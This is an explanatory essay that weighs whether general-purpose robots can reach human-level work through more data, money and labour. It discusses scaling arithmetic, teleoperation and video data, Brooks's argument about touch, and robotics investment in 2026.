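# Reaching human-level work in a general robot by spending more money and labour: the case for and against

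## The claim, and how robots learn to work

A general robot is one that people can use for many physical jobs without redesigning it for each. Industrial robots have existed for decades, but a typical one repeats a few motions in a space that engineers built around it. In recent years companies and universities have tried to make robots more general by training large neural networks to control robot arms and humanoid bodies, using methods borrowed from language models such as ChatGPT. Some people call this field physical AI. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the field still has no agreed definition or set of core problems.

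There is no shortage of confidence, though. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, describes a widespread belief in San Francisco AI circles that humanoid robots will soon take over all physical labour. One common ground for such a belief is a claim about money, which is best put as a conditional:

> If developers keep to known methods and have enough money and labour to spend on them, they will produce a general robot that works at a human level.

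The conditional leaves open whether anyone will spend that much. It must be more precise before anyone can test it. "Enough" needs an upper limit, because otherwise a believer could answer every failure by proposing a larger budget. A sensible limit is the amount that companies and governments could plausibly raise. "Known" here means known in late 2026.

### What counts as human-level work

Human-level work performance means doing a paid task as reliably, as fast and as cheaply as a competent human worker, in the place where the work happens. The three measures are tied together:

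cost per finished task = hourly cost / (attempts per hour × share of attempts that succeed)

If a robot never fails and costs a third as much per hour as a worker, but works at a quarter of the worker's speed, each finished task costs a third more than when the worker does it. Failures cost more than the formula accounts for, because someone has to clean up what the robot breaks.

Reliability is harder to achieve than it looks because most jobs have many steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a robot gets each one right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It would finish about 36% of its attempts (0.95^20). To finish 95% of them, it would have to get each step right about 99.74% of the time.

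Demonstration videos are a poor guide to any of this. Newman points out that a video may show one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid the hard parts, with cuts that hide how slow the robot is. In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) describes the commercial bar as working quickly and reliably outside a carefully selected demo.

The employment test is a useful yardstick for the range of tasks. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed it in 2005 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He replied to colleagues who might find this far too hard that "humans do all of those things". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* includes a sample of 22 of the jobs, of which about eight are mainly manual: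 housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, machine assembler and hand packer. *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides by Nilsson (2008), puts the full list at more than 1,500 jobs.

According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson also amended his test so that a job counts if people could automate it, even if nobody has, since many jobs will disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, suggests giving machines the vocational exam for each job, and doubts that any single person could pass a long list of them. A general robot therefore faces a harder test than any one worker does, because it has to match a different competent person in each job.

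The claim also requires a single kind of machine. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the abstract of Nilsson's article, which rejects special-purpose systems in favour of general ones that people can teach. This matters for a claim about money because a rich enough government could perhaps automate many jobs one at a time, with a separate machine and team of engineers for each, without proving anything about general robots.

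The employment test is crude in that a robot that did half the tasks in every job would score zero. Finer measures exist. For example, *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) rates 52 human work abilities, from a US database of occupations called O\*NET, by how closely each relates to 16 robot capabilities. Spatial orientation scores highest, at 11.75 out of 16, and deductive reasoning scores 5.75. But such scores show only where robotics is relevant to an occupation. Even a high score doesn't establish that a robot can do the job, so the employment test remains the better target.

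### More inputs, better engineering, breakthroughs

Developers can pursue that target through quantitative investment, which means buying more of the inputs that known methods already use, such as data, computing, robots and staff. They can also make ordinary engineering improvements, such as a sturdier gripper, for which a competent team knows what to build and roughly how. A breakthrough is an advance whose content nobody could have specified when planning the spending.

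The claim about money allows quantitative investment. On any fair reading it also allows ordinary engineering, since nobody can spend billions on robots without improving them. It excludes breakthroughs, so much depends on where engineering ends and breakthroughs begin, and people disagree about that even for past advances.

Google announced a robot model called RT-2 in July 2023. Earlier that year it had built PaLM-E, a model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that took in images and text and put out robot commands in English. A second, smaller model turned the English into movements. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the RT-2 team had a "simple" plan to drop the smaller model and train the large one to put out the movements itself. Combining language models with robots was an "obvious" direction for Google. The rest of the work was labour,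 for which Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots, and had workers steer them through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months.

Yet the same article understandably calls RT-2 a breakthrough. When researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it carried the can to a photograph of her, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. Karol Hausman, then a member of the team, remembers this as the moment when it "clicked for us that it could actually work". The team could write down its method beforehand but could not know how far the result would generalise.

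RT-2 was large-scale engineering under the definition above, which looks at the content of the advance, but anyone who cares more about how surprising the result was will call it a breakthrough. Even people who like the word disagree about where it applies. This Week in Robotic Learning's *A guide to VLAs* uses "seminal breakthrough" for RT-1, Google's model of December 2022. Hindsight makes agreement harder, because after any success the ingredients seem to have been available all along. The only fair procedure is for people to write down which advances they are counting on before the money is spent.

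### How people train a robot

Training usually starts with recordings of people doing tasks. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely while a computer stores the robot's state and camera images. The great advantage, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), is that the robot's body can do what was recorded, because that body did it. But every hour of recording ties up a robot and a person. The operator often cannot feel the object, which makes delicate work clumsy, and Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful.

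Handheld grippers let people record tasks without a robot. A person does the task with a gripper like the robot's, fitted with a camera, and software works out the gripper's path. People can record in any kitchen they can enter, but only tasks that such a gripper can manage.

Egocentric video, filmed from the point of view of the person working, is easier still to collect, since the person just uses their hands. The difficulty is in the software, which has to translate the hand's movements into movements of whatever the robot has at the end of its arm. In 2026 UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reported on one such system, HumanEgo. With 30 minutes of human demonstrations per task, it reached an average success rate of 92.5% on four tasks, and with 15 minutes it reached 75%. It also outperformed training on teleoperation data collected over the same amount of time,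 by 41%. This is a striking result for half an hour of filming, but it covers only four tasks, and the system still failed about once in every 13 attempts.

Once the recordings exist, training repeats a short cycle:

1. The computer picks one moment from a recording and gives the model the camera images, often with the robot's joint positions and a written instruction.
2. The model predicts the next action. In RT-2 the prediction was a row of numbers, which included three for the position of the gripper, three for its rotation and one for how far to open it.
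3. The computer compares this with the movement in the recording. The gap is the next-action prediction error.
4. An algorithm called gradient descent shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap.

In the simplest version, a model with parameters θ takes what the robot senses at moment t, o_t, and outputs f(o_t; θ), a prediction of the recorded action a_t. Training adjusts θ to minimise the average of |f(o_t; θ) − a_t|^2 over all recorded moments. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning because the model copies a person.

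A robot whose average error is small can still fail to finish a task. If it drifts slightly off course, it sees a scene that its training data hardly covers, so its next prediction is worse, and the mistakes compound. One remedy is reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trial and error. Physical Intelligence, the company that Hausman left Google to run, has used it for making coffee and folding laundry. According to Understanding AI, some attempts ran without supervision, while in others people watched and stepped in when the robot went wrong.

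Developers usually start the cycle with pretraining, which means training a model on a large and varied body of data before adapting it to a task. RT-2 and most of its successors, known as vision-language-action models, were first trained on text and images from the internet, then on robot actions. The internet data allows a robot to recognise Taylor Swift, for example. Google and a coalition of laboratories found in the RT-X project that recordings from other kinds of robot also help.

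The last stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on data from one task. It can require very little data. The Robot Report quotes an engineer at the robotics company Generalist who recorded about 50 episodes, four minutes in all, to fit a model to a tape dispenser. The robot could then work the dispenser up to ten times in a row. The motion takes about a second, and a work shift would require far more than ten repetitions.

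### Why nobody can download the data

A language model can train on almost any text, because the next word, which it learns to predict, is already in the text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the accessible stock of good text is around 300 trillion tokens. People wrote all of that text for their own reasons, but they don't normally record joint angles and grip forces when they cook a meal or lay a pipe.

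So people mostly have to build robot data, as Lambert (2023) observed in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*. Google's kitchens produced 130,000 recordings in 17 months, or about 20 per robot per day if all 13 robots were in use throughout.

Online video is an obvious place to look for more training data, since it includes millions of clips of people using their hands. But a clip does not include the commands or forces that would reproduce the movement on a robot. In 2023 Lambert wanted to see a link between YouTube and robot control but thought it "a bit too far out". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have since built something close to one, at least for handling objects. According to CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data*, their system can use any video that focuses on a person manipulating an object. If methods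 like this keep improving, the data shortage may be temporary, but that would not settle whether robots improve predictably as the data grows.

### Moravec's paradox

People who doubt that robots will follow the path of language models often appeal to Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that animals have had a billion years to perfect seeing and moving, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and only seems hard because people are bad at it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both,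 but researchers ignore them because they are dull or hopeless. The remaining tasks would seem to support the paradox whether or not it is true. Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when performance improved sharply, largely because faster chips made ideas from the 1980s practical. His objection seems right to me as a point about prediction. The paradox is a fair description of robotics so far, but it is little help in judging whether the next advance needs money or a new idea.

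### Where the three views part

People who think that money and labour are enough expect robotics to repeat the history of language models, and the large sums now going into robot companies are partly a bet that they are right. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg believe that scaling diverse data and model capacity will give robots general-purpose intelligence. If they are right, the remaining work is enormous but of a known kind, and forecasters can predict progress by extrapolating from past trends.

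Others think that at least one necessary advance is missing, and that nobody can predict what it will be or when it will come. In Vanderbilt University's *Dean Matthew Johnson-Roberson on the Automated Podcast* (2026), Johnson-Roberson says robotics has data, models and momentum but lacks the simple learning objective that helped language models scale so quickly. Predicting the next action is about as simple as an objective can be, so he may mean that it works only where someone has recorded the actions, while next-word prediction works on nearly everything people have written. Even if he is right about the gap, researchers would still need to find out how to fill it.

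Some people may accept that necessary advances are still missing and yet be optimistic about spending. On this view, enough research effort produces breakthroughs at a predictable rate, so a forecaster can estimate when the next one will come without knowing what it will be. The estimate requires a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the breakthrough happens given that it has not happened yet, and some idea of how far extra money raises that rate.

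The two sides disagree about whether performance keeps rising with data until it reaches the reliability a job demands, or levels off below that. They also disagree about whether human work includes something that recordings of movement cannot supply. Touch may be one such thing. Newman estimates that the human hand has roughly 17,000 tactile sensors, and finds no robot hand that comes close to its combination of sensitivity, strength and flexibility. If something is missing, the next questions are whether anyone could have planned for it, and how much sooner breakthroughs arrive when researchers double their effort. The questions about breakthroughs hardly matter if more data and more robots are enough to reach the required reliability. If they are not enough, the dispute is about whether anyone can honestly estimate how long the breakthroughs will take.

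## The case that more money and labour are enough

The largest robotics research conference ended its 2025 meeting with a debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Six leading roboticists took part, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a commentary on the event, calls the question perhaps the most pressing in the field.

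People who answer yes seldom spell out the whole argument. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. General learning methods improve as developers give them more data and computing.
2. Physical work is learnable from examples, since people learn it that way.
3. Robots lag behind language models because they have had far less data.
4. Developers can pay people to produce the missing data.
5. The market for labour is big enough to repay the cost.

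If the first three premises are true, enough data will produce a general robot. The last two concern whether anyone could afford that much.

Robot companies make many of these arguments openly. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, used the heading "Generalization is a Data Problem" in its announcement *Introducing Index*. According to Sequoia Capital, Hausman and Springenberg of Physical Intelligence also believe that a lack of intelligence, not hardware, has held robots back. Premise 3 depends on them being right, because more recordings cannot improve a robot's hands.

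### The precedent from other fields

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known defence of premise 1. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saw a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but then progress stalled and a more general method that could use more computing power overtook those programs.

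The clearest case is chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, with the help of programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, so the methods that can use more of it eventually win.

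Sutton's essay supports the claim about money less than people often assume. He argues that general methods win, but he doesn't claim that researchers already have the one they need. Go took two decades longer than chess, and Sutton writes that "breakthrough progress eventually arrives", which means researchers may still need a breakthrough. The essay is also about computing, which gets cheaper without any effort by roboticists, while an hour of a person's work does not.

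In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model 117 times larger than its predecessor. It had been trained only to predict the next word, but it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern took this as evidence for a bolder version of the argument, the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers find a network design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Gwern contrasts this with a weak hypothesis, attributed to Google's laboratory DeepMind at the time, that each part of an intelligent system can scale but researchers still have to invent the parts one by one.

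The claim about money depends on the strong hypothesis, and on its "once" condition having already been met for robots. Gwern had doubted for years that the condition would be met even for text, because training might require more text than exists or the networks might be the wrong kind. Gwern also quotes a story by the physicist Edward Teller about Niels Bohr, who said in 1939 that nobody could separate the uranium for an atomic bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. When Bohr later visited Los Alamos, he told Teller, "You have done just that."

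Commenters in online forums make a similar comparison for robots. One imagines chemists who discover how to release energy by fission in 1880 but cannot get enough refined material until 1944, and who look like failures until then. The commenter argues that robots disappoint because nobody has built at the needed scale, since only hundreds of the necessary machines exist and each costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Others argue that manufacturing, farming, construction and most cleaning are solvable with enough investment, because a computer can simulate the work and score every attempt.

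The point about hardware is already out of date. According to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, Chinese companies made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world's total. One model sells for around €11,650. If a shortage of machines is the main obstacle, it should matter less each year.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that every success achieved through scale so far has also required substantial human ingenuity. For example, people designed the front end of the networks that learned to label images in the 2010s so that they would treat an object as the same wherever it appeared in the picture. Learning this from scratch would have taken many times more computation. Brooks argues that people also build in human knowledge when they prepare and label an enormous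 training set. A fair comparison would count everything each method requires, including all this work.

Brooks's image example is weaker now. Gwern points out that the Vision Transformer, a more uniform design, got competitive results on images once researchers enlarged the models and datasets. But somebody had to invent the transformer too, so Brooks's general point still holds.

Developers in 2026 can already use all past inventions, so Brooks's history counts against the claim that more money and labour are enough only if robots need further inventions. The history does give some reason to expect that they will, since a field in which every success took new ideas will probably need a few more.

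### The price of 100,000 years

Premise 3 is at least easy to quantify. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then covered about one year. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, accepts Sutton's lesson and expects general robots to arrive eventually, but he asks when, since at that rate of data collection they would take 100,000 years.

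The gap of 100,000 years looks less daunting as a sum of money. Counted round the clock, it is about 876 million hours. Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, interviewed Gao Bo, a mother in Shandong province who is paid 20 yuan ($3) an hour to film herself doing chores. At her wage, 876 million hours would cost $2.6 billion. At $20 an hour, they would cost about $17.5 billion, which large technology companies can still raise.

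So premise 4 looks plausible when measured against Goldberg's number. But that number describes how much data language models used, and nobody has shown that robots need the same amount. They may need much less or far more. The estimate also assumes that an hour of Gao's video is as useful as an hour of robot data.

### Whether cheap data can replace robot data

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks it isn't. In *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues against relying on substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation, videos of people, and recordings from handheld grippers. (A spork is a cross between a spoon and a fork.) The argument has four steps:

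1. Someone has to decide how the substitute corresponds to the robot, for instance which movement of a gripper matches which movement of a hand.
2. The correspondence holds only for some behaviour, so the robot can learn only what works in both settings.
3. As models become more powerful, they get better at telling the substitute from the real thing, and less of what they learn carries over.
4. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but then they also hide information that it needs in order to generalise.

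On this view, substitutes are useful as a supplement. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) quotes Levine describing them as "a source of knowledge about what can happen in the real world". Goldberg has a similar complaint about simulation, which works well for walking, flying and backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. This weakens the forum argument that simulated practice makes most physical jobs solvable.

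One reader objected that Levine's argument is close to a tautology, since the best training is the real thing, and that the interesting question is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player can build most of their skill in drills and then move on to strong opponents. This is a good objection because Levine's argument does not specify how much of the training must be real. HumanEgo, the Maryland system that learned better from human video than from teleoperation, also suggests that substitutes can teach a robot a lot, at least on four tasks.

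If Levine is right, though, data becomes much more expensive:

cost per useful hour = (operator's wage + robot's hourly cost) / share of recordings that are useful

If a robot costs $50,000 and lasts 10,000 hours, it costs $5 an hour. If the operator earns $3 an hour and a quarter of the recorded hours are useful, each useful hour costs $32, and 876 million of them cost $28 billion. If the operator earns $20 an hour, the total is about $88 billion. Only governments and the largest companies could spend that much, but the sums aren't absurd. The work would also wear out about 350,000 robots, 27 times China's output of humanoids in 2025.

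Levine's solution is for robots to collect data while doing useful work. Customers would then fund the data collection, and the data would make the robots useful to more customers, a cycle the industry calls a flywheel. In 2025 Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thinks less about when robotics will be finished than about when the flywheel starts, which "could be very soon". Developers can start it earlier if they choose a narrower job for the robots.

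Ambi Robotics, Goldberg's company, has done this on a small scale. It collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. A machine drops a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. This data is about packages, but general robots need more varied data, and the general robots that could collect it do not exist yet. Goldberg proposes expanding from each job into similar ones, using conventional engineering where learning is not reliable enough. This is consistent with the claim that more money and labour are enough, as long as the engineering uses known methods.

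### One task at a time

Some people think robots need less ability than the debate assumes. RethinkX's *Myth* (2026), an article from a group that forecasts technological disruption, argues that automating labour does not require artificial general intelligence, a machine that can think as flexibly as a person. A robot that folds laundry, welds a seam or picks fruit only has to be good at that task. When its software falls short, a person can operate it remotely, and recordings of that work help train the next version.

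The article's evidence is that narrow systems already far exceed people at valuable tasks. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the structures of proteins but can do nothing else. This shows that superhuman performance at one task does not require general intelligence. It is weaker evidence that more money is enough, because AlphaFold was a new method for a problem that had been open for 50 years.

The larger difficulty is cost. If each new task needs its own data, engineers and testing, the total cost grows with the number of tasks, and the jobs on Nilsson's list contain many. The task-by-task approach leads to a general robot only if each task makes the next one cheaper to learn. Teleoperation can cover the tasks robots can't yet do for a while, but it mostly moves the labour elsewhere, perhaps to a place with lower wages.

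### What people are buying in 2026

Investors are acting as if more money and labour will be enough. Venture capital for humanoid robot companies had reached nearly $12 billion for 2026 by the end of November, more than double the record set in 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). In June the German company Neura Robotics closed a funding round worth up to $1.4 billion, which GTAI's *Robotics Company Sets New German VC Financing Record* (2026) describes as the largest ever in Germany. In November investors led by SoftBank put $500 million into Agile Robots of Munich, which plans to make about 2,000 humanoids this year (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*). China's central government has set up venture funds worth 1 trillion yuan (€120 billion) over 20 years, although MERICS notes that robotics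 shares them with other new technologies.

Computing takes a large share. In September Figure announced that it would initially commit $3.5 billion for up to 100,000 Nvidia chips and said it intends to go beyond $6 billion. The first chips are due in the second half of 2027. Figure had raised nearly $2 billion in total, according to eWeek's *Figure AI Commits $3.5B to Nscale Compute for Its Humanoid Robot Push*, so it will presumably need new money to meet the commitment. It has also promised to spend over $1 billion in 12 months on data and computing, including an app that pays people to film their work.

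The rest of the effort is human labour, much of it in China. By January, local governments there had reportedly set up dozens of robot training centres (SiliconANGLE, *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots*, 2026). One Shanghai company employed hundreds of young people who spent their days wearing virtual reality headsets and exoskeletons. Sixth Tone's *Inside China's Robot Training Factory* describes a 4,000-square-metre site in Shanghai where operators guide robots through thousands of everyday tasks. Another company told China Daily (2026) that it planned a site in Fujian where each robot would work 24 hours a day.

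Recording people without robots is growing even faster. Rest of World reports that the retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years and eventually to involve 100,000 employees and 500,000 outside workers. In San Francisco, Memories.ai pays gig workers to wear a camera that weighs less than 45 grams. The company told Shao that the workers recorded over 1 million hours in the first month, and it aims for 10 million by March 2027. According to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026), thousands of Indian factory workers also wear cameras, and many fear for their jobs.

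Robots are less productive so far. A man in Beijing paid 149 yuan ($22) for a three-hour visit from a robot made by X Square Robot. The robot, whose main task was to collect data, took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing and another hour to arrange his shoes. A human housekeeper did most of the chores.

This spending makes premise 4 believable as far as quantity goes, but it is not evidence that the data will work. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the approach is "not a super-crazy idea" but "very unproven".

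### Where "enough" could hide an impossible number

All five premises are partly empirical, but some are better supported than others. Premise 2 is true of people, but they learn physical work by practising with a body that can feel, and often from a handful of examples. Brooks takes the small number of examples as a sign that something is missing from machine learning. Supporters can reply that robots may learn less efficiently than people and still succeed, since they can pool their experience. That seems a fair reply, provided the extra examples are affordable.

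Premise 5 looks plausible for a robot that matches a worker. If ten million robots each saved $10,000 a year, the total would be $100 billion a year, enough to justify most of the sums above. The case for buying present robots is weaker. MERICS cites a Chinese securities firm's estimate that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan, or two years' labour costs for one worker, while the average price is 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The estimate assumes the robot replaces a whole worker. The founder of the robot maker UBTech says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, which would halve the acceptable price to 80,000 yuan unless the robot works extra shifts.

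The most serious doubt is about premise 1, because a method can keep improving with scale and still never get good enough at a price anyone can pay. GPT-3 is a useful example. Gwern gives this formula for its prediction error, or loss, where C is the amount of computing that goes into training:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

The exponent is 0.048, so halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much computing (2^(1/0.048)). Hage, in *Scaling Hypothesis*, reports an estimate by Gwern that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a person, and that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much computing as GPT-3 used. Hage estimates the cost at about $10 trillion.

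Nobody has spent anything like that on training a language model, yet current models match or beat people at much written work. One reason is that researchers found better methods. This is encouraging for robotics, but it doesn't support the claim that known methods are enough.

The same arithmetic applies to robots. Take the 20-step job again, in which a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time has to cut its failures to roughly a twentieth to become reliable. Suppose it reached 95% with 10 million hours of recordings, which cost $30 million at Gao's wage, and that its failure rate falls in proportion to D^(−α), where D is the amount of data. It then needs 20^(1/α) times as much data:

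| α | Data needed | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 times | $600 million |
| 1/2 | 400 times | $12 billion |
| 1/3 | 8,000 times | $240 billion |
| 1/4 | 160,000 times | $4.8 trillion |

With an α of 1/2, the data would cost about as much as venture investors put into humanoids in 2026. With an α of 1/4, recording it would take 800 million people working full-time for a year. The starting figures behind these estimates are invented, and real robots may not follow such a neat curve. But the claim that money and labour are enough depends on an assumption about α that only experiments on robots can test.

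## The case that a necessary part is still missing

The exponent α describes how quickly failures become rarer as data grows. But if a robot fails because its training data leaves something out, more data of the same kind will not help. A more cautious formula would include a floor:

failure rate = F + k × D^(−α)

Here k is a constant, and F is the failure rate that remains however much data of that kind the robot gets. The 20-step job requires a failure rate of at most about 0.26% per step. If F is 1%, the robot will finish at most about 82% of its attempts (0.99^20), even with an unlimited budget.

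Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) argued in effect that robots trained on video have such a floor, because video leaves out touch. Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. He has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't make humanoids, but his argument doesn't depend on readers trusting him.

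### Brooks on touch

Speech recognition, image labelling and language models are the three great successes of learning from data. Brooks points out that engineers carefully prepared the data for all three, though people often call these systems end-to-end, meaning that raw data goes in and answers come out.

For speech, researchers cut the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. Much of this technique comes from the telephone network, whose engineers had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. For images, researchers arranged the pixels in a grid and added the front end that Brooks had described in his reply to Sutton. For text, a program splits the words into tokens, and English needs about 50,000 different ones. GPT-3 then turned each token into 12,288 numbers that reflect how it relates to other tokens.

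People already know how to record speech, pictures and writing, send them elsewhere and replay them to someone who will understand, but nobody has such a method for touch. Brooks concludes that companies training robots on video are collecting the wrong data, and that more of it cannot make up for what it lacks. He singles out Figure and Tesla, which had both announced plans to train robots on videos of people working.

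His evidence that touch matters so much comes mostly from studies of people. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long. The hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, according to a review of Johansson's early work. These receptors come in four types, which differ in how quickly they adapt to pressure and how large an area they cover. Research from David Ginty's laboratory at Harvard has brought the number of known families of touch neurons to 15. One kind of nerve ending detects the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and force.

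The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The woman had relied on her fingertips all her life and had no time to adapt, yet she still lit the match. A reader similarly suggested to Brooks that a machine might learn the same task from different inputs. Brooks replied that he doesn't object to other sensors and only denies that ordinary cameras will be enough. A better example than the match, which he gives elsewhere in the comments, is reaching into a bag pocket that you can't see into and pulling out the right object.

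Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most robot models learn which action to take from current sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a dexterous robot may need to learn both the plan and the adjustments. He is more tentative about this than about the rest of his argument, which doesn't depend on it.

### Which part the replies answer

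*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, from the robotics newsletter It Can Think, replies directly to Brooks that "everyone knows this". Figure's newest robot has touch sensors in its hands, and 1X's home robot, Neo, can measure force through the tendons that move it. Many robots also have cameras in the hand, which can partly substitute for touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the company's robot can detect a force of three grams with its fingertips and has used touch and palm cameras to pick out a single pill and push exactly 5 ml from a syringe.

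This is a good answer to the charge that companies ignore touch, but it doesn't provide the data. During teleoperation the robot can record readings from touch sensors in its fingers, but the operator usually feels none of it, so the recording shows decisions the operator made without touch. *It Can Think* concedes this and places some hope in reinforcement learning, in which the robot can use all its sensors.

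Handheld recording devices are meant to make robot training data cheaper and more varied. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* credits much of the boom in robot learning to UMI, a handheld gripper, and ALOHA, a set of cheap arms for teleoperation. A mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. But a handheld gripper with only a camera records images and movement, the kind of data Brooks thinks is insufficient. The gripper also needs touch sensors, and some researchers have built one with them.

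Other critics point to what robots do by sight. *Learning tactile perception from high-bandwidth single-point sensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding from an early project that "tactile sensing is not necessary to manipulate real-world objects". The roboticist Benjie Holson, then a colleague of Brooks, explained why a robot can fold laundry without touch. It only has to pinch and let go, an error of one to three centimetres does no harm, and a camera can show whether the grasp worked. These successes show that robots don't always need touch, but Brooks's claim is about the whole range of human handwork, which a general robot has to cover and which includes many tasks that leave less room for error than laundry.

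### What happens when robots can feel

Researchers have run much better tests since Brooks wrote. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, trained a robot arm on the same demonstrations with and without touch pads on its fingers, and with and without a camera on its wrist. All versions had other cameras watching the scene. On three tasks that depend on contact, the robot succeeded this often in 60 attempts:

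| Task | No wrist camera, no touch | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

The bag task is close to Brooks's own example, though easier, since the robot didn't have to tell several objects apart. A wrist camera was enough for half the attempts, so sight was some help, but touch helped far more. When Yang and colleagues had the robot place a rigid block, touch made no difference. This supports a moderate version of Brooks's claim, in which the floor F is high for some tasks and close to zero for others.

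Touch sensors don't help automatically, however. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 22,889 hours of first-person video and then on only 100 hours of robot data with touch. It scored 65% over 12 delicate tasks, against 35% for the best model without touch. When they simply fed touch signals into a well-known model from Physical Intelligence, its score fell from 17% to 6%. Their own model has a separate part for touch, which corrects the planned movement several times while the robot carries it out. These results are good evidence for Brooks's more general point that the form of the input matters as well as the amount.

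*Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (Han, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to supplying what Brooks said was missing. Han, Peng and colleagues argue that touch has lacked a common format, a large body of data and an established training method. Some sensors measure magnetic fields, some measure electrical resistance, and some use a tiny camera behind a soft gel, so a model trained on one sensor cannot use readings from another. Their system assigns each reading to a position on a standard fingertip, then hides part of the signal and learns to predict a compressed description of the hidden part. They trained it on about 5,000 hours of touch recordings, two thirds of which came from people wearing gloves. When they added it to four existing robot models, success across 26 real tasks rose by 14 to 26 percentage points. Adding raw touch signals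 instead gave at most about half that gain.

The supply of touch data has grown quickly. In December 2025, *OPENTOUCH* (2025) introduced a 5.1-hour dataset, which it described as the first to combine first-person video with touch from the full hand in everyday settings. In *TouchScale*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 500 hours of touch data with one type of glove, and training on it raised a robot's average success on four tasks from 22.5% to 57.5%. Companies may also get some touch data from video they already own. *EgoTac* (2026) describes a model, trained on more than 5.7 million images paired with touch readings, that estimates contact and force from first-person video. However, its estimates of forces that leave no visible trace are only guesses.

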